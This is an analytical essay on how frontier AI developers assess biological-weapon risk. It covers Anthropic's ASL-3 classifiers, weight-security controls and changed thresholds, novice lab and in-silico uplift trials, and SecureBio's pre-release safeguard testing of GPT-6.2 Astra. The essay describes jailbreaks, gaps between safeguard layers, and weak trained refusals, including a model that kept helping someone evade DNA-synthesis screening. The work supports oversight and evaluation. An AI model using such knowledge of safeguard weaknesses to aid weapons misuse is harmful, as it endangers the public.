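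The safeguards were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past them on question after question. Experts had told Anthropic that a weapons project would need help over a long period and many conversations. The company therefore did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

Anthropic still expected some jailbreaks to succeed. It ran slower checks on past conversations, paid outsiders who found universal jailbreaks and watched criminal forums for others. It planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of learning of a jailbreak. It also let organisations it had vetted apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

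In early testing, Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its ordinary safety tests, and the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer. However, those prompts were simple, undisguised requests, and outside testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the model weights from theft. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically.

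A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a hypothetical example, a thief copying two terabytes of model weights would need about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but 23 days at a megabyte per second. The slower rate would give the security team a good chance of noticing. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

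ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing model weights. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The company argues in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is plausible if the thief keeps the weights private, but a thief who published them would make the unguarded model available to everyone.

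### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to the 2025 threshold but excludes nuclear and radiological weapons.

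CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to do the whole job, from design to use. Without the model, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so a model can still reach the threshold even if last year's model was nearly as helpful.

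In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, went to a few trusted partners. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

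The two statements are compatible because a model can provide uplift to a team without being able to replace an expert, which is what CB-2 is about. Suppose a project has ten difficult parts, and the model cuts the time for nine of them from a year to a month. If it gets the tenth wrong, and only a world-leading specialist could get it right, the team still needs that specialist, so the model has not crossed CB-2 even though it has helped a great deal.

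But the risk to society depends on how likely such teams are to succeed, and a model can raise that likelihood without replacing anyone. If the nine faster parts leave a team enough time and money to find a specialist, its chance of success might rise from 1% to 3%. The model would then have tripled the risk while remaining below the threshold.

The judgment also depends on wording that Anthropic changed two weeks before it published the card. In 2025, the higher threshold covered models that could substantially uplift state programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic's description of the threat included speeding up existing work. The revised definition took effect on 26 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it replaced a description focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification.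 Under the 2025 wording, a model that significantly uplifts well-resourced attackers would be hard to place below the higher threshold.

A good argument for the new wording is that almost any capable research assistant provides some uplift, and nobody has agreed how much is "substantial". Substitution is easier to test, because evaluators can give the model to generalists and see whether they match specialists who work without it.

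Anthropic apparently ran something like this test. jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the card, describes a tabletop study in which teams of generalist biologists with Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. If the summary is accurate, the result is evidence for substitution, but not proof, because a tabletop exercise tests only planning and the specialists in a study are unlikely to be among the few hundred people the definition refers to.

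Anthropic seems to have applied a different burden of proof at CB-2. In May 2025 it applied the higher standard because the call was close, but in June 2026 it found that the model was below the threshold even though the call was closer than usual. Since the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic states whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold and no longer has to show that the model is sufficiently far below it. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, similarly describes less emphasis on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

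The change in reasoning made less practical difference than it might suggest, because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Fable 5 has the ASL-3 classifiers plus new ones that cover a wider range of biology and chemistry. When one of the new classifiers is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In its launch post, Anthropic conceded that these safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. If a model does cross CB-2, Anthropic likewise plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most likely threats.

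In July 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2 by comparing it with Mythos 5. It judged that the new model posed no greater chemical or biological risk, so it applied the same ASL-3 protections that Opus 4.8 had. Comparing models saves a lot of testing, but the result is only as reliable as the judgment on Mythos 5, which was the least clear that Anthropic had made. The comparison also does not explain why Opus 5 did not need the wider classifiers on Fable 5.

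Some dangerous users fit neither definition, such as a team of experts making a known weapon. They have more than the basic training CB-1 describes, and they are not developing the kind of novel weapon CB-2 covers. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people without the necessary ability, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already had expertise. The classifiers screen both experts and novices, so the gap is mainly in what Anthropic measures and reports.

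### The 2026 rewrite and the promise to pause

The thresholds belong to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023. The original version centered on commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

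On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-1, for example, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not unconditionally commit to meeting that standard itself.

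Anthropic also agreed to publish a list of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its own progress publicly.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, while the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet.

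The argument is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose the model that provides it most readily, so a pause by Anthropic protects nobody if a rival sells an equally capable model with no classifier. The argument is much weaker when Anthropic's model is the most capable available, because the attacker then has no equivalent to switch to.

It can also be self-fulfilling, because if every leading company refuses to pause alone, none will pause, and each can cite the others as its reason. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, which is also when competitors are most likely to continue. Critics had doubted Anthropic's commitments before the rewrite. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared as Opus 4 was about to launch. Two months earlier, the company had dropped a promise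 to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

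Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without triggering either promise. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and in its current policy it says it would strongly consider doing so. Because pausing is optional, an auditor could not treat a decision not to pause as a breach.

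### What an auditor could check

Most of the procedure leaves records that an auditor could check. For the plan-writing trial, she could confirm the size of the groups, the two-day limit and that the control group had no access to Claude. She could check that Anthropic set its 2.8-times threshold before it saw the scores, and ask whether the markers knew which group wrote each plan. She could also compare the scores in the system card with the original marking sheets, and check that the second team's criticisms reached the chief executive.

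In a 2024 internal review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but weak elicitation could lead evaluators to underestimate what the model can do.

An auditor could also check whether the safeguards matched the decision, including on products that run on other companies' cloud services. For Mythos 5, whose first partners defend important software, the auditor would ask whether a company that Anthropic vetted for cybersecurity work also received fewer restrictions on biology. The auditor could also test a sample of requests for access to the model weights and count the security staff. ASL-3 called for roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles.

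The ASL-3 standard called for independent checks and sample-based audits of the security controls, with the findings going to management. A corporate internal audit function would also report them to the board. The current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

External review of the conclusions is mostly optional for biology. Anthropic must commission a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, can also request one.

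An audit cannot settle whether 2.8 times is the right threshold or whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. In 2025 Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, or how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, a question that a later randomized trial studied in the laboratory. Other experts could reasonably set different thresholds, and OpenAI rates biological capability on its own scale.

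An auditor can still make the judgment easier to challenge. She could ask for the experts' names and qualifications, any written dissent, and the reasons for each change to a definition. Before the next model is tested, she could also ask Anthropic to write down which results would persuade it that the model had crossed CB-2, including whether it would be enough for generalists with the model to beat specialists again.

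## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Anthropic's plan-writing trial measured how well people could write plans with a model's help. It was much less clear whether they could then do the work in a laboratory, because the few earlier hands-on studies were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, and about half of them had AI models to help. The models made no detectable difference to how many people completed the main tasks.

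### How the trial worked

Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were more like the people with a basic technical background in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than like the general public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

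Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core of that process: cell culture, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production, using a virus that does not cause disease. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try each task as often as time allowed.

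Both groups could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, as is usual in capability tests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so that the AI group would start with some practice.

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

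### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One fewer success in the internet group would have made the rates nearly equal, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI were exactly the internet group's 6.6%, this interval would correspond to between about one and 13 successes in a group of 77. The data are compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

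The table shows what the result would have been with different numbers of successes in the AI group. It assumes five successes in the internet group and uses the test Hong and colleagues had chosen, which is for a benefit from AI at the 5% significance level.

| Successes among 77 people with AI | Success rate | Ratio to the internet group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the actual result) | 5.2% | 0.8 | No |
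| 7 | 9.1% | 1.4 | No |
| 10 | 13.0% | 2.0 | No |
| 13 | 16.9% | 2.6 | Yes |

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, because there were so few successes in the internet group. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out an effect of that size.

The researchers had planned for many more successes, choosing the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with a good record, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%,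 perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Results on the easier tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 53 people in the AI group succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 in the internet group (55.3%). The P value was 0.059, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in molecular cloning.

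### The estimate of 1.4 times per task

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the planned statistical tests were weak, so Hong and colleagues added a post hoc Bayesian analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. Their model assumes that AI's effects are similar but not identical across tasks, so plentiful evidence on one task can inform the estimate for another. It also allows for some participants being better at every task.

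They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a "typical" reverse genetics task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at such a task with the internet alone. With AI the best estimate is 28, but the interval runs from 15, which would mean that the models get in the way, to 52. (The upper limit happens to match that of the earlier interval, although the calculations are different.)

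The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, although the direct count gives 0.79. The two differ because the analysis pools results across tasks. Only nine people completed the core sequence, while 95 succeeded at cell culture, so the easier tasks supply much of the information. Pooling is reasonable if a model that helps with cell culture helps about as much with the other tasks. Molecular cloning gives some reason to doubt this, because the AI group had trouble getting correct answers there.

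Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift on a task is probably modest, likely below 2.6 times. This upper limit is useful because some people had feared far larger effects, but it applies only to single tasks, novices and the models of that summer. Pooling was a sensible response to the shortage of successes, and other versions of the analysis gave broadly similar averages. But choosing an analysis after seeing the data gives researchers more freedom to reach a tidy answer, so a new trial should register this analysis in advance.

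### What the participants' transcripts added

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and cannot easily learn from text. If so, better models would not help novices much. In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND tested this explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

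The molecular cloning task required participants to choose the right components and method before doing anything by hand. A model should be good at this part, since it requires only reading and reasoning. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original data recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if poor hands-on skill had stopped the other 44.

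But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original records.

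The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

If the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 of the 60 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spot a bad answer may also be more careful in the lab. 17 people made the right choices and still failed, so a lack of practical skill remained an obstacle.

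The counts also cover only the AI group. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although the AI group made its first requests sooner. The bad advice therefore explains why AI users did not outperform the other group at a stage where they should have had an advantage, but it does not show that they would have done better without the models.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and nobody knows how many novices would complete a task using the better advice.

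Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue more broadly against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they say the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The internet group's results give this view some support. More than half the group managed cell culture without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder, and five people completed all the core tasks. However, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials on hand, and an attacker would have to arrange both first.

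### Novices at a computer

In the same month as the laboratory results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large benefit from AI. The study, by the data company Scale AI with SecureBio and university researchers, used many of the same models but took place entirely on computers ("in silico").

Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, with or without AI. The trial had eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

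AI access raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.4, which is a fairer comparison with the laboratory trial's 1.42.

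AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology design exercise, they scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%. Everyone in that exercise received the published paper containing the key method, so help finding it made little difference. Some models also refused to answer, and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The best-known of the eight sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to measure whether someone can work out why an experiment went wrong. In this study, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list and received no credit for a partly correct answer. On a question with five statements, random guessing would succeed one time in 32, or about 3%. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, not far above guessing. Novices with AI scored 27.7%, higher than the 22.2% that expert virologists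 had scored without AI.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so their score understates what a working laboratory could do. The novices' scores come from only ten people, although each answered many questions. Novices with AI did not beat the experts on every test, scoring 25.3% to the experts' 32.5% in molecular biology.

Models now score far above both groups when they take the virology test alone. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by the spring of 2026, about as well as teams of leading virologists. The score is therefore no longer much use for ruling out danger, which was its main value to developers when models still did worse than experts.

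Scores from different developers may also come from different questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model released that November, uses only the text questions, omitting the 172 of 279 that need images. (Hindustan Times reports that the full test has 322 questions.) Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, so the baseline hardly changes, but a model that reads images poorly would score higher without the image questions. An auditor comparing two scores should first check that they cover the same questions.

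Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the people with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and concluded that current safeguards barely hinder misuse. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material and many of its questions may have contained nothing that should trigger the safeguards.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

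A test question already describes the problem, usually in an expert's words, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice that something looks wrong, decide that it matters and describe it well enough for a model to help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that tests built from charts and images in scientific papers leave out much of this difficulty. OpenAI's own test, published in November 2026, has models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It should be more realistic, but it also tests the model rather than the person using it.

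Mistakes can also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice early in an experiment can ruin everything after it, while a wrong answer on a test loses only one question. If a novice follows advice that is right 90% of the time through ten independent decisions, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. An expert would catch some of the errors before acting on them. Participants could start again, but it can take days to discover that an attempt has failed, and they had only eight weeks.

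Novices using a model do much worse than the model alone, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices who used them. Some participants distrusted good answers, and others could not tell which of several models was right. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, neither using the models more nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture.

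Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

These differences mostly suggest that written tests overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory, but the tests could also understate it. A nearly correct answer earns no credit on a test, but in a laboratory it may get someone past a step where they would otherwise have given up. The AI group's lead on 21 of the 22 steps is consistent with this. A developer should therefore treat a high virology score as a reason to investigate further and should not convert it into an estimate of uplift.

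### What the trial cannot show

The trial tested models from mid-2025, all of which developers have since replaced. OpenAI released GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI group would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These predictions look cautious given the evidence that newer models give better advice, and Parry and colleagues acknowledge that test scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

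The trial also involved only novices. The same model might help a trained scientist more, because she is more likely to recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or less, because she has less to learn. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns teams of well-trained people attempting something new, and a trial of beginners following established methods provides almost no evidence about them. A developer could reasonably cite the trial when discussing CB-1, provided that the developer also says which models the participants used.

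The work was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked participants to join the steps into one project. But participants worked alone for about 20 hours a week and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could take a year and work with others.

One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), says researchers do not yet know whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

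### What a decisive follow-up would need

A new trial would most obviously need more successes to count. With the internet group's actual success rate and the original standard of 90% power, it would need about 350 people in each group to detect a doubling. Detecting a 1.42-fold effect on the full core sequence would take about 1,600 in each. The smaller trial is feasible. The original trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 a person, so one with 700 people would cost less than $9 million even if every cost rose in proportion, and most costs are fixed, according to METR's post.

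Researchers could also get more information from each participant by allowing more time, or by registering progress through the steps as a main outcome. The second option costs less, but it measures something less alarming, because someone who gets two steps further and then fails has not made a virus.

A third group using mid-2025 models would help separate improvements in the models from improvements in how people use them. Participants should have more than four hours of training, since an attacker who depends on a model has a strong reason to learn to use it well. Independent reviewers should check the advice given to each person and the choices made in every group, including the one without AI, to see directly how often a wrong answer caused a failure.

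Studying trained scientists would require a separate trial. According to METR's post, that trial would probably be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. The post recommends starting pilots now.

Before either trial begins, developers should write down what they would do about each possible result. For reference, if 25% of an AI group succeeded and only 5% of an internet group did, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%. According to METR's post, classifiers probably take months to build, so a company that waits for such a result before starting on them would have none ready to deploy.

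A trial of any design is hard to fit into developers' release schedules. Developers released four frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, and they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. METR's post therefore proposes running trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. A company following that schedule would sometimes learn that a model needed stronger safeguards only after launching it. The company could still add them to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to copies of a model whose weights it has published, so the trial would have to come before the release for those models.

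## SecureBio's outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards

In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, tested whether the safeguards on OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra stopped dangerous requests. Such a test can be done within weeks, while a laboratory trial takes months. SecureBio found that one layer of protection hardly worked on one benchmark, although versions with the full set of safeguards refused every request in it. OpenAI strengthened that layer before the launch.

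OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model to the public.

SecureBio reported its early findings in time for OpenAI to act on them. If it had held everything for its final report, OpenAI would have had four days to repair the model and arrange a new test, and a company with a launch date might well have postponed the repair.

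### One model with three sets of safeguards

OpenAI supplied several versions of the same underlying model. One, called "railfree", had no biological safeguards. In another, OpenAI had disabled only the biological classifiers, so any refusal had to come from the model's own training. The rest had all the safeguards that customers would encounter.

| Version | Trained refusals | Classifiers | What a test of it isolates |
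|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | No | No | The model's raw ability |
| Classifiers off | Yes | No | The trained refusals |
| Full production | Yes | Yes | The whole system, as customers use it |

SecureBio's week-long test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 did not allow these comparisons because the biological filter was off throughout. The results therefore could not show how well the finished product was protected.

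The railfree version is useful because refusals lower a capability score, sometimes by a lot. On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge about biological risks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. Since the weights are identical, most of the difference in scores presumably comes from refusals.

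Testers without a railfree version of a model have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 60% if refusals count as wrong answers, 86% if they are left out, and 90% if they count as right answers. SecureBio leaves them out, which assumes the model would have done about as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as right, which gives roughly an upper limit.

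Counting refusals as correct can move a model across a capability threshold. It raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0% on a test for which OpenAI's indicative threshold for High biological capability is 80%.

### Mixed changes in ability

With its classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to solve through shortcuts, which is some evidence that the score reflects real knowledge of virology. It also did modestly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised biological knowledge.

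SecureBio also gave the model long tasks on a computer. In one set, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools using the scientific papers about them. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on these tasks, in some cases beating the published results.

SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step in biological capability. A developer that repeated its safeguard tests only after a jump in capability would therefore have had little reason to repeat them for GPT-6.2 Astra, and would have missed what SecureBio found next.

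### The weak refusals behind the classifiers

Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion benchmark measures whether a model can help someone get around that screening. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra scored without safeguards. The model could therefore give real help, so much of the protection against this misuse depended on whether it refused.

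The first version with its classifiers off refused 2.1% of the requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that the same help could still work for a harmful sequence.

In every version with production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request. Someone who tested only the finished product would therefore have recorded a 100% refusal rate both before and after OpenAI's repair.

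A hypothetical example shows why the model's own refusals still matter behind a classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 3% of dangerous requests. A model that refuses only 2.1% of those would answer about 2.9% of all dangerous requests, while one that refuses 90% would answer 0.3%. But a tester who sent 30 dangerous requests to the finished product would have a 41% chance of seeing no failures even with the model that rarely refuses. With the classifier off, the same 30 requests would make the difference between the two models obvious.

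The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. This may overstate their combined protection, because a wording that gets past a classifier may also get past the model's training. Testers can find out whether the same trick defeats both layers only by attacking them together as well as separately.

SecureBio says trained refusals would have to work without the classifiers if someone found a jailbreak that bypassed the classifiers, or if the developer turned them off for trusted customers.

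After SecureBio's first report, OpenAI quickly supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off. However, a benchmark that revealed a fault is a weak test of the fix, because a developer that knows which behaviour failed can train a model to refuse that kind of request without improving its other refusals. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did only this, but checking would require requests the company had not seen, on related subjects.

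OpenAI had also noticed a broader weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol both resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted what the two newer models refuse, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The two weaknesses may have had the same cause, though this is a guess.

A refusal rate on a fixed list of requests is also weak evidence of how well a model resists a persistent attacker, who can reword a request each time the model declines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an automated attacker changes its approach based on the model's replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. OpenAI runs this test without its production safeguards and acknowledges that the result covers only one layer of protection. SecureBio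 likewise assessed the model separately from those safeguards.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI made its own assessment of the model's biological capability, which it published on launch day in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capability, the lower of its two levels. (It rated the model Critical for cyber capability.)

The levels come from OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the general definitions, and the framework itself adds definitions specific to biology and chemistry.

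| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General definition | Could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm |
| In biology and chemistry | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help to make a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention when connected to equipment |
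| When safeguards are necessary | Before release | During development as well |

OpenAI's levels resemble Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, but the upper levels have different criteria. CB-2 depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, while OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether it can enable an expert to make something new. A model that greatly helped an expert but could not replace her might therefore reach Critical while staying below CB-2.

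The GPT-6.2 card has separate sections for the evaluations OpenAI used for each level. OpenAI probably used much the same tests as the eight listed in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which appeared less than three weeks earlier. Four of these deal with help a novice would need: answering questions about laboratory protocols, working out why an experiment failed, troubleshooting in virology, and knowledge of biological risks. The other four, which include predicting how a protein will function and whether a virus can enter a cell, are closer to original research and fit the Critical level better.

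The case for a High rating was already strong before anyone tested GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, had passed the High thresholds on three of four evaluations after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, found in the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the High tests and made small net progress on the Critical ones. A slight decline from a High model is no reason to lower the rating, so the harder question was whether GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical.

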